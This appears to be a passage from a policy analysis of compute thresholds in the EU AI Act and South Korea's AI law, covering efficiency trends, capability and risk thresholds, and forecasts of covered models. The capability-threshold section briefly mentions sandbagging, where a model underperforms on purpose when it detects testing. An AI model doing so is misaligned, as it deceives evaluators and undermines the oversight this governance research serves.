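If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of three each year, it will still be just above the EU's threshold after two years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, it will be far below the threshold by then, and a company could rent the chips for about $2 million even at today's prices.

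The catch-up rate is the more useful one for a regulator because it shows how long a capability will remain limited to very large models. The newsletter puts the overall gain at about ten times a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. At ten times, a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP would require only 10^25 a year later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that open models that can run on a personal computer reach the capabilities of leading models in less than a year, which points to a similar delay from different evidence.

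These are averages over many tasks. The compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall much faster or more slowly, and there may be no benchmark that measures that ability.

### Computation after training

A user can also get better results from a finished model by giving it more computation. The model might reason for longer, or make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

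1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

This takes very little computation compared with training. If a model the size of R1 writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, 100 attempts take about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of its training compute. In practice the attempts are not fully independent, and the model cannot solve some problems however many attempts it makes.

The gain from extra inference compute also depends on how easily someone can tell whether an attempt has succeeded. An intruder knows at once whether an attack has worked. Someone trying to make a pathogen would need laboratory work to test each suggestion, so 100 suggestions would be much less useful to them. Extra inference compute therefore adds more to the risk of cyberattacks than to some biological risks, although the training compute is the same for both.

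Reinforcement learning connects training and inference compute by teaching a model to make good use of long reasoning. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this extra training can take very little compute and still raise performance considerably. A threshold counts the compute used for this training but not the compute used for the reasoning it makes possible.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. Adding inference to the count would be difficult. A popular chatbot would reach an enormous total even if most people used it for harmless questions, such as how to cook something, while a criminal's 100 attempts would add almost nothing. The developer also can't know before release how much computation its customers will use on a hard problem. But it can test the model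 with a large amount of computation, and a regulator could require it to do so.

### Hooker's critique

In July 2024, before any of these models appeared, Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a language model developer, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* presents her argument to policymakers. The company has an interest in the outcome, though this doesn't weaken her evidence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still cites her and calls falling compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to this kind of regulation.

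*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) shows how quickly small models had improved. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 easily outperformed the 180-billion-parameter Falcon. This is strong evidence against judging a model by its size but weaker evidence against judging it by compute, because developers can train a small model on far more data, which uses more compute.

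She also doubts that anyone can choose the right number, because scaling laws, which researchers frequently fit to fewer than 100 models, don't reliably predict when a model will be able to do something dangerous. Neither the EU nor the United States had justified its figure with evidence that risk rises sharply at that level. One model, xTrimoPGLM, had already reached six times the American threshold for biological models, although it did not seem clearly riskier than earlier ones. A developer could avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

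Her most direct example is two models trained with the same amount of compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike, although the one without safety training is much more likely to help a criminal. Another objection, that laws did not specify which operations to count, was fair in 2024, but the European Commission's guidelines have since addressed much of it.

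Hooker proposes to replace the fixed figure with a threshold that moves automatically. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of models on an index that combines compute with other measures, such as tests for biological risk. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and rises as incomes do. The method would always select some models in current use.

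A percentage also has problems. If developers registered 200 models, regulators would examine 10 to 20, but if they registered 2,000, most of them tiny, regulators would examine 100 to 200. The number examined in a year would be the same whether 30 models were dangerous or none were. A developer also would not know before training whether its model would be near the top, since that depends on what its competitors release.

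### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler cite Hooker when they concede that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but they think her essay "lacks nuance" about what a threshold is for. They would use compute only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks first whether a pollutant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological assessment only if it does.

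This answers Hooker's example of the two models fairly well. Both would exceed the threshold, and the later tests would show that only one refuses dangerous requests. It also works well for a large but weak model, whose developer could drop unnecessary precautions after the tests.

Later tests do not help with DeepSeek's R1. They can clear a harmless model that the compute threshold caught, but they can't catch a dangerous model that it missed, because nobody has to test models below the threshold. As efficient models fall below it, such misses become more common.

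Heim and Koessler foresaw the problem and suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten, or lowering the threshold as efficiency improves. Lowering it fast enough would be hard. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023. To cover the same level of capability three years later, the threshold would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^23 if efficiency triples each year, or to 4.6 × 10^22 if it increases sixfold each year. The lower figure is below 10^23, the level the European Commission treats as an indication that a model is general-purpose. Renting the chips for a training run at the lower figure would cost about $32,000, so the Act's strictest duties would reach university departments.

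Other considerations weigh against lowering the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26, so regulators would have more models to examine even if the thresholds stayed where they are. Heim and Koessler argue that a given capability may become less dangerous as society learns to defend itself, so a threshold need not fall as quickly as efficiency improves. Their argument is reasonable for software flaws that companies can fix, but less convincing for dangers against which defences take years to build.

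The best remaining defence of the filter is that new dangers should appear first in the largest models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. GPT-5 is an exception. Still, a threshold some way below the largest training runs would probably catch most leading models, even if they used a tenth of the maximum compute. If tests then revealed a dangerous ability, by the estimates in the table, governments and companies would have between seven months and two years to prepare before a model below the EU's threshold could match it.

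The reply therefore holds for early warning, but not for controlling a danger that already takes little compute to create. A law needs another way to cover models that pose such a danger, such as the EU's power to designate them, and South Korea's decree has none. Its threshold also leaves little margin, since a leading model that used a quarter of GPT-4.5's projected compute would fall below it.

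### Capability thresholds

One alternative to raw compute is "effective compute", which multiplies a model's training compute by the efficiency gained since some reference date. If efficiency rose sixfold a year for two years, 3 × 10^24 FLOP would count as about 10^26. But nobody knows the right multiplier. Over the same two years, a regulator that assumed 16-fold annual gains would get a figure 28 times as high as one that assumed threefold gains. Heim and Koessler think companies can use the measure internally but advise against putting it into law for now.

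A capability threshold tests what a model can do instead of inferring it from compute. It might apply, for example, once a model can guide an untrained person through producing a dangerous pathogen. Most of the tests are either benchmarks, which use the same questions for every model, or red-teaming of a particular model.

| Type of threshold | What it measures | When a developer can first apply it | How it tends to fail |
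|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Before training | Misses efficient models |
| Capability | What a model can do in tests | During training, on unfinished versions | Tests miss an ability, or someone hides it |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Before training, in principle | Estimates rest on little evidence |

A capability threshold would treat R1 the same as a much larger model that performed equally well. But test results come too late to help developers decide how well to protect the early part of a training run from theft, and forecasts of those results are unreliable.

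Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. A small change in the wording of a question can change the answer, so a tester who words questions badly may conclude that a model knows little. In the earlier example of the computer system, a tester who gave the model one attempt would report a success rate of 5%, but an attacker who gave it 100 would almost always get in. Later training can also add abilities, and the developer might not repeat the tests for every version.

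A company can deliberately tune its model to do badly on tests, or choose tests on which it looks harmless. A model might also underperform on purpose if it detects that it is being tested, a behavior researchers call sandbagging. Outsiders find test results harder to check than a compute figure because they need access to the model and the skill to test it.

An average score is little help here. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models were better at programming and worse at recognising places from images than expected from their overall scores. A model with an unremarkable average could still be excellent at finding weaknesses in software. A capability threshold needs separate tests for each danger, and it can't cover a danger that nobody thought to test for.

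### Risk thresholds

A capability is only one part of a risk. The same hacking ability does more damage where hospitals run outdated software, and safeguards may stop most people from using it. A risk threshold accounts for this by limiting the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. Koessler and colleagues describe such limits in other industries. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

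Suppose a regulator allows a model to raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by at most 0.1 percentage points. Experts think 50 criminal groups would try to use it for such an attack each year, and it would give each a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The added risk is about 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 percentage points, five times the limit. Safeguards that stop nine groups out of ten would reduce it to 0.05 points. But if the experts had underestimated each group's chance by a factor of five, the added risk would be 0.25 points even with the safeguards, which is above the limit, and the model should not have been released.

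An error of that size is easy to make. Aircraft engineers have decades of records on how often parts fail, but nobody has comparable records of catastrophes caused by AI. Experts have to imagine how harm might happen, and they may miss the route an attacker eventually takes. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to prefer the lower estimate. Developers can't run capability tests on a model before training it. They could in principle estimate its risk at that stage, but the estimate would be even less certain because they would first have to predict what the model could do.

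For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds. In the cyberattack example, the regulator would estimate how good at hacking a model must be to push the risk above the limit of 0.1 percentage points. That skill level would be the capability threshold, and the company would need safeguards in place before releasing a model that reached it. If the experts later changed their estimates, the regulator could move the capability threshold without changing how much risk it would accept.

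Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which involves weighing a model's benefits against harm to people who may never use it. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds now but consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them.

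## Which models the Korean and EU tests catch

South Korea and the EU both combine a compute threshold with a judgement about capability or risk. They do so differently, so a developer may have strict duties for a model in one jurisdiction but not the other.

| | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | At least 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Legal force of the figure | A condition that every covered system must meet | A presumption of high-impact capabilities |
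| Further conditions | State-of-the-art technology, and a possible broad and significant impact on life, safety or basic rights | None |
| Rebuttal | No formal procedure | The developer can argue that its model is an exception |
| Route below the figure | None | Designation by the Commission |
| What the test applies to | AI systems of any kind | General-purpose AI models |
| Who can change the figure | President and Cabinet | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |

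South Korea's decree covers a system only if it meets both the compute threshold and further conditions. The EU can designate models that fall below its compute threshold, and exceeding the threshold does not settle whether a model is covered. The EU's rules for general-purpose models also start from a compute figure, which the Korea Herald left out when it contrasted South Korea's technical thresholds with the EU's rules about particular uses.

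The South Korean ministry drew on both the EU's and California's figures when it chose its own, according to The Asia Business Daily, and has indicated that it may adjust the standard later. Its figure is the same as California's, so it is unclear how the EU's influenced the choice.

### Four models under both tests

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the easiest model to classify. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and rates the estimate as precise because it could calculate it from the number of parameters and the amount of data. That is almost four times the EU's threshold but only 38% of South Korea's. The EU therefore presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, while in South Korea Meta has no safety duty for it under Article 32.

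Meta would have a good argument against the presumption. The EU compares a model with the most advanced ones, and by the end of 2024 DeepSeek-V3 had beaten Llama on most of DeepSeek's tests, with less than a tenth of the training compute. Meta released Llama before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to comply, and by then the model will be three years old. If the Commission rejected the argument, Meta would have to assess large-scale risks from Llama, although the presumption doesn't apply to the stronger V3.

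xAI's Grok 4 is above both figures. Park cites an Epoch AI estimate of 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 50 times the EU's figure and five times South Korea's. In the EU, the presumption applies even if the estimate is far too high. In South Korea, the ministry would still have to decide whether Grok 4 uses state-of-the-art technology and whether it poses a broad enough risk.

Whether Grok 4 meets the technology requirement may depend on the date of the comparison. Grok 4 came out in 2025, before the South Korean Act took effect, and the decree does not specify whether to compare a system with its rivals at release or with those on the market today. If the comparison is with today's models, xAI could lose its duties for an unchanged Grok 4 because other companies had released something better. The government said in January 2026 that no model in the world qualified, which implies that it did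 not consider Grok 4 covered even then.

Whether GPT-4.5 meets South Korea's threshold depends on which outside estimate is used. In 2025, Epoch AI listed the model at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. The later Epoch AI figure that Park cites is 3.8 × 10^26, almost six times as high and well above the threshold. Epoch AI derived the lower figure from benchmark scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute was known. Both figures put GPT-4.5 above the EU's threshold. The lower one gives some support to the ministry's statement, but only for this model. For Grok 3, Grok 4's predecessor, Epoch AI used xAI's hardware and training time to estimate 4.6 × 10^26 operations, which is also above the Korean threshold.

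Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations and it performs as well as the best models in the world. Renting the chips might cost about $2.8 million. DeepSeek's R1 came close to this in January 2025, at least in reasoning. The hypothetical model's training compute is 4% of South Korea's threshold, so its developer would have no safety duty there. If a software firm built the model into a hiring program, South Korea's rules on high-impact AI could apply to the program, but they would not require the model's developer to test whether it can break into computers.

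In the EU, the Commission could designate the model, and in practice the stricter duties would begin with that decision.

The last case is a system trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that can only balance supply and demand on a national power grid. South Korea's safety duty covers AI systems in general. The system could well meet the risk condition, because an error could cut off power to hospitals and homes. It might also use state-of-the-art technology, though the decree doesn't specify whether to compare it with other grid software or with AI in general.

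The EU's systemic-risk rules would not apply to this system, because Article 51, as published on the European Commission's website, covers only general-purpose models. The Commission could not designate it as a systemic-risk model either. Running a power grid would probably count as a high-risk use, so the developer would have duties under the Act's rules for such uses once those took effect. It would then have to make the system accurate and robust for its purpose, but it would not have the specific duty to protect a systemic-risk model's parameters from theft.

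No such system is publicly known. Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 operations in biology, audio and game-playing and found none, and the system in the example would need 20 times as much. For now, South Korea's wider scope makes little practical difference. The largest non-language models that Epoch AI found were video generators. It thinks OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably took more than 10^25 operations, but calls those estimates speculative. The EU's rules would probably cover them, because the European Commission's guidelines treat the ability to generate video from text as a sign that a model of this size is general-purpose.

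### How many models exceed each figure

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 operations, up to about mid-2025. It went through recent releases from companies with enough chips for such a training run, then looked for models with high benchmark scores and for popular open models. It did not count fine-tuned versions of the same model separately.

The total is uncertain because Epoch AI rated only nine of the 33 estimates as precise and called ten speculative. It also named 22 other models that it believed were below 10^25 but could not rule out. Six of the 33 estimates are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so a small error could put those models below the threshold. For Inflection-2.5, one of the six, the developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch AI still listed the model at 1.0 × 10^25 because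 it outperformed an earlier Inflection model trained with that amount.

Only Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 on the list. The Opus 4 estimate, 1.5 × 10^26, is speculative. Epoch AI thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so Opus 4 may not reach South Korea's threshold either.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning projected how many released models would exceed each compute threshold in later years. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals, and the totals include models from earlier years.

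| End of year | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They started with all the computation that companies use for AI. One source suggested that it grows 3.4-fold a year and another 6.3-fold. They gave the lower rate three times as much weight, which they admit is subjective:

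(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1

They then assumed that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They also assumed that the largest training run gets 5% to 50% of each year's training compute, and that the rest is spread over models of different sizes as it was from 2017 to 2023.

For example, suppose developers use 2 × 10^27 operations in a year to train the models they release, and the largest run uses a fifth of that, or 4 × 10^26. Models within a factor of ten of the largest have historically used about 90% of the total, or 1.8 × 10^27 in this example. If these models average 1.2 × 10^26 each, there are 15. Kumar and Manning ran this kind of calculation 1,000 times with different growth rates and shares to produce the intervals.

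The method gives 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found. This is encouraging, although the paper set the size of that year's largest model to match the records. The actual numbers for 2020 to 2023 also all fell within the paper's intervals, but this is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because the method was built using data from the same years.

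Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a separate forecast for 10^26 FLOP, based on spending on the largest computing cluster. In its main projection, that spending reaches $200 billion by 2030, and the number of models above 10^26 rises from about 30 at the start of 2027 to more than 200 by 2030. If investment stalls at clusters of about $30 billion, there would be about 10 models at the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. If companies expect AI to automate much of the economy and build a cluster costing $1 trillion, there would be about 80 models at the start of 2027 and 528 by 2030.

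The two forecasts agree fairly well for the end of 2026, with medians of 24 and about 30. But both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they could share mistakes. The database includes models that are, for example, widely cited, expensive or used by more than a million people a month. Most of the largest models qualify, but many smaller ones do not. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations, and only 156 counted as notable. As the largest training runs grow further beyond 10^25 operations, the forecasts will probably miss more of the models above that threshold.

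Neither forecast gives the number of models a law will cover. Some developers release models only in China, and the EU's rules don't apply to those. Companies that modify a model heavily could add to the total. The forecasts also assume that developers will keep spending compute on large released models much as they did before 2024, but a leading company may prefer a smaller model with more reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

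In South Korea, the number of models above 10^26 is the most the safety duty could cover, not counting specialised systems, which the forecasts leave out. A critic writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that a threshold ten times as high as the EU's ensures that very few models will ever qualify. That was a fair description of 2025, but if Kumar and Manning are roughly right, dozens of models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. Only the conditions on technology and risk could then keep the covered group small.

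### Why a fixed figure catches more models each year

When the largest training run used 5 × 10^25 operations, a model exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 only if its training used more than a fifth as many. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, it reaches 8 × 10^26 operations two years later, and a model trained with just over one-eightieth as many exceeds the threshold. The rule was meant for the leading companies, but it then also covers companies well behind them.

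Kumar and Manning's figures imply that every tenfold increase in the gap between the largest training run and the threshold adds about 15 models to the number that cross it each year. The median forecast is about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. Models between a tenth and a hundredth of the size of that run together use about 9% of all training compute, a tenth of what the larger models use. But each also needs only about a tenth as much, so there are roughly as many of them as there are larger models.

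Fourfold growth is about 0.6 of a tenfold step (log₁₀ 4 ≈ 0.6), so each year should bring about 0.6 × 15 = 9 more new models than the year before. The median forecast for 10^25 follows this pattern closely, rising by 22 models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

A regulator could keep the number of models steady by raising the threshold, one of the responses Epoch AI mentions. Kumar and Manning expect 27 models above 10^27 at the end of 2028, close to the 23 above 10^25 at the end of 2024. The threshold would have to rise a hundredfold in four years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

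Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold rather than raise it, so a regulator has to choose between supervising a stable number of developers and supervising everyone who can reach a particular level of capability.

### Thresholds tied to the largest training run

A relative threshold covers models trained with at least a set fraction of the compute used for the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning describe a version that a regulator would update every three months. At the start of each period, the regulator would record the compute used to train the largest existing model, and the threshold for models trained in the next three months would be a tenth of that. If the largest model had used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it.

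If the threshold were set as a fraction of the largest training run, the number of new models it covers each year would stay fairly constant, and a regulator could plan its staff around that number. For a threshold at a tenth of the largest run, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. A threshold at about a third of the largest run would cover 6 to 8 a year, and one at about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24.

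Epoch AI uses another relative definition in its database, where a model is "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it was released. This limits how many models can qualify at any one time, but if six companies trained models with almost the same amount of compute, the sixth would miss the label by a few per cent.

A relative threshold shares the main drawback of South Korea's state-of-the-art condition, which is that it can exempt a model that is still dangerous. Suppose a company trains a model in February with 6 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold in the example. In March, a competitor finishes a run of 2 × 10^27, which raises the threshold to 2 × 10^26 in April. A third company could then train a model identical to the February one without having any safety duties. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice between a fixed threshold and a relative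 one depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the leaders.

A single wasteful training run could also raise the threshold. A company would be unlikely to do this on purpose, since a run of 10^27 operations would cost about $700 million in chip rental even at a low rate. But an enormous run might produce a disappointing model, and competitors' better models would then fall below the threshold.

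A regulator would also need to know how much compute the largest training run used. Outside estimates can differ as much as the two for GPT-4.5 do. The EU's AI Office could use the figures developers report to it, but it would have no report on a model that a company trained but never offered in Europe.

The EU's test for high-impact capabilities and South Korea's state-of-the-art condition both depend on how a model compares with others, and neither sets a numerical threshold. If a model falls behind, South Korea's condition can end the developer's safety duty by itself, while an EU developer has to persuade the Commission that its model no longer qualifies.

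### Covering harmless models and missing dangerous ones

Any compute threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Heim and Koessler point out that a low threshold tends to include too many models and a high one too few, and that nobody knows enough about the risks to find the right level. The EU's lower threshold creates more unnecessary work for developers, while South Korea's higher one makes it more likely that a dangerous model is subject to no safety duties.

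Suppose 80 models exceed 10^25 operations and 20 of them also exceed 10^26. Suppose also that ten models in the world are dangerous enough to need strict safety measures: six above 10^26, three between the two figures and one below both. The EU's presumption would cover nine of the ten, along with 71 models that don't need the measures. If South Korea's extra conditions worked perfectly, its test would cover only the six dangerous models above 10^26. If the ministry applied those conditions as strictly as it seems to have done in January 2026, the test might cover no models at all.

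Whether the EU's wider coverage is worth its cost depends on how likely a disaster is, and nobody can measure that well enough to settle the question. Suppose unnecessary compliance costs $2 million per model, or $142 million for the 71. Suppose also that each dangerous model adds a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million, and that the duties halve that chance. Covering three more dangerous models than South Korea does would then prevent an expected loss of $150 million, slightly more than the cost. The benefit would be only $15 million if the chance of a disaster were 0.1%, and $750 million if it were 5%.

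A better argument for the EU's approach is that missing a dangerous model is harder to correct than testing a harmless one. Testing a harmless model wastes some time and money, but nobody can recall a dangerous open model after its release. The EU can also add dangerous models below its compute threshold and exclude harmless ones above it, while South Korea can only exclude harmless systems above its threshold.

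However, unnecessary coverage also uses up the regulator's time. The AI Office's safety team has 38 people. If it stayed that size and all the models in Kumar and Manning's median forecast were available in Europe, there would be about two models above 10^25 per team member at the end of 2026 and more than four at the end of 2028. At some point, raising the EU's threshold could help the Commission find more of the dangerous models, if it used the time saved to look for them below the threshold.

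South Korea's high threshold is easier to defend because other countries regulate the same developers. A company that sells a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations in both South Korea and the EU has to test it under the EU's rules, even though South Korea doesn't require it, and South Korean users benefit from any safeguards the company adds. But the company reports serious incidents under those rules to the EU's AI Office, not to the ministry in Seoul. The EU's rules also wouldn't protect South Koreans from a model that its developer didn't offer in Europe.

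### Predictability and the regulator's expertise

Developers can predict from planned compute when they will be exempt in South Korea and when they will probably be covered in the EU. In South Korea, a company planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows it will have no safety duty under Article 32, whatever the model can do. A company planning 3 × 10^26 operations might have one, because the other two conditions have no published measure. In the EU, a company planning either run can expect to be covered and can hire safety staff before training starts. A company planning a run below 10^25 operations can't be sure it will be exempt, because the Commission might designate its model later.

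The EU's arrangement suits large developers better than South Korea's does, since they can usually afford to comply and mostly want to know their duties early. It suits a small company with an unusually efficient model less well. In South Korea, such a company has no cause for concern, and the uncertainty falls on companies that can pay lawyers to deal with it.

The tests also require different things of the regulator. An official can apply the EU's presumption with a reliable compute figure, without understanding what the model can do. The Commission needs expertise when a developer objects, or when it considers designating a model or changing the threshold. Most of that work concerns individual models, so the Commission can start with the most worrying ones.

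South Korea needs expert judgement for every system trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, because compute alone doesn't determine whether the rules apply. That was manageable when only a few models were that large. By the end of 2028, the ministry might have to judge the technology and risks of about 80, most of them probably foreign. The Act creates a legal basis for an AI Safety Institute, which could help with these assessments. But if a developer considers its system exempt, the institute would have to rely on public benchmarks and whatever the developer had published.
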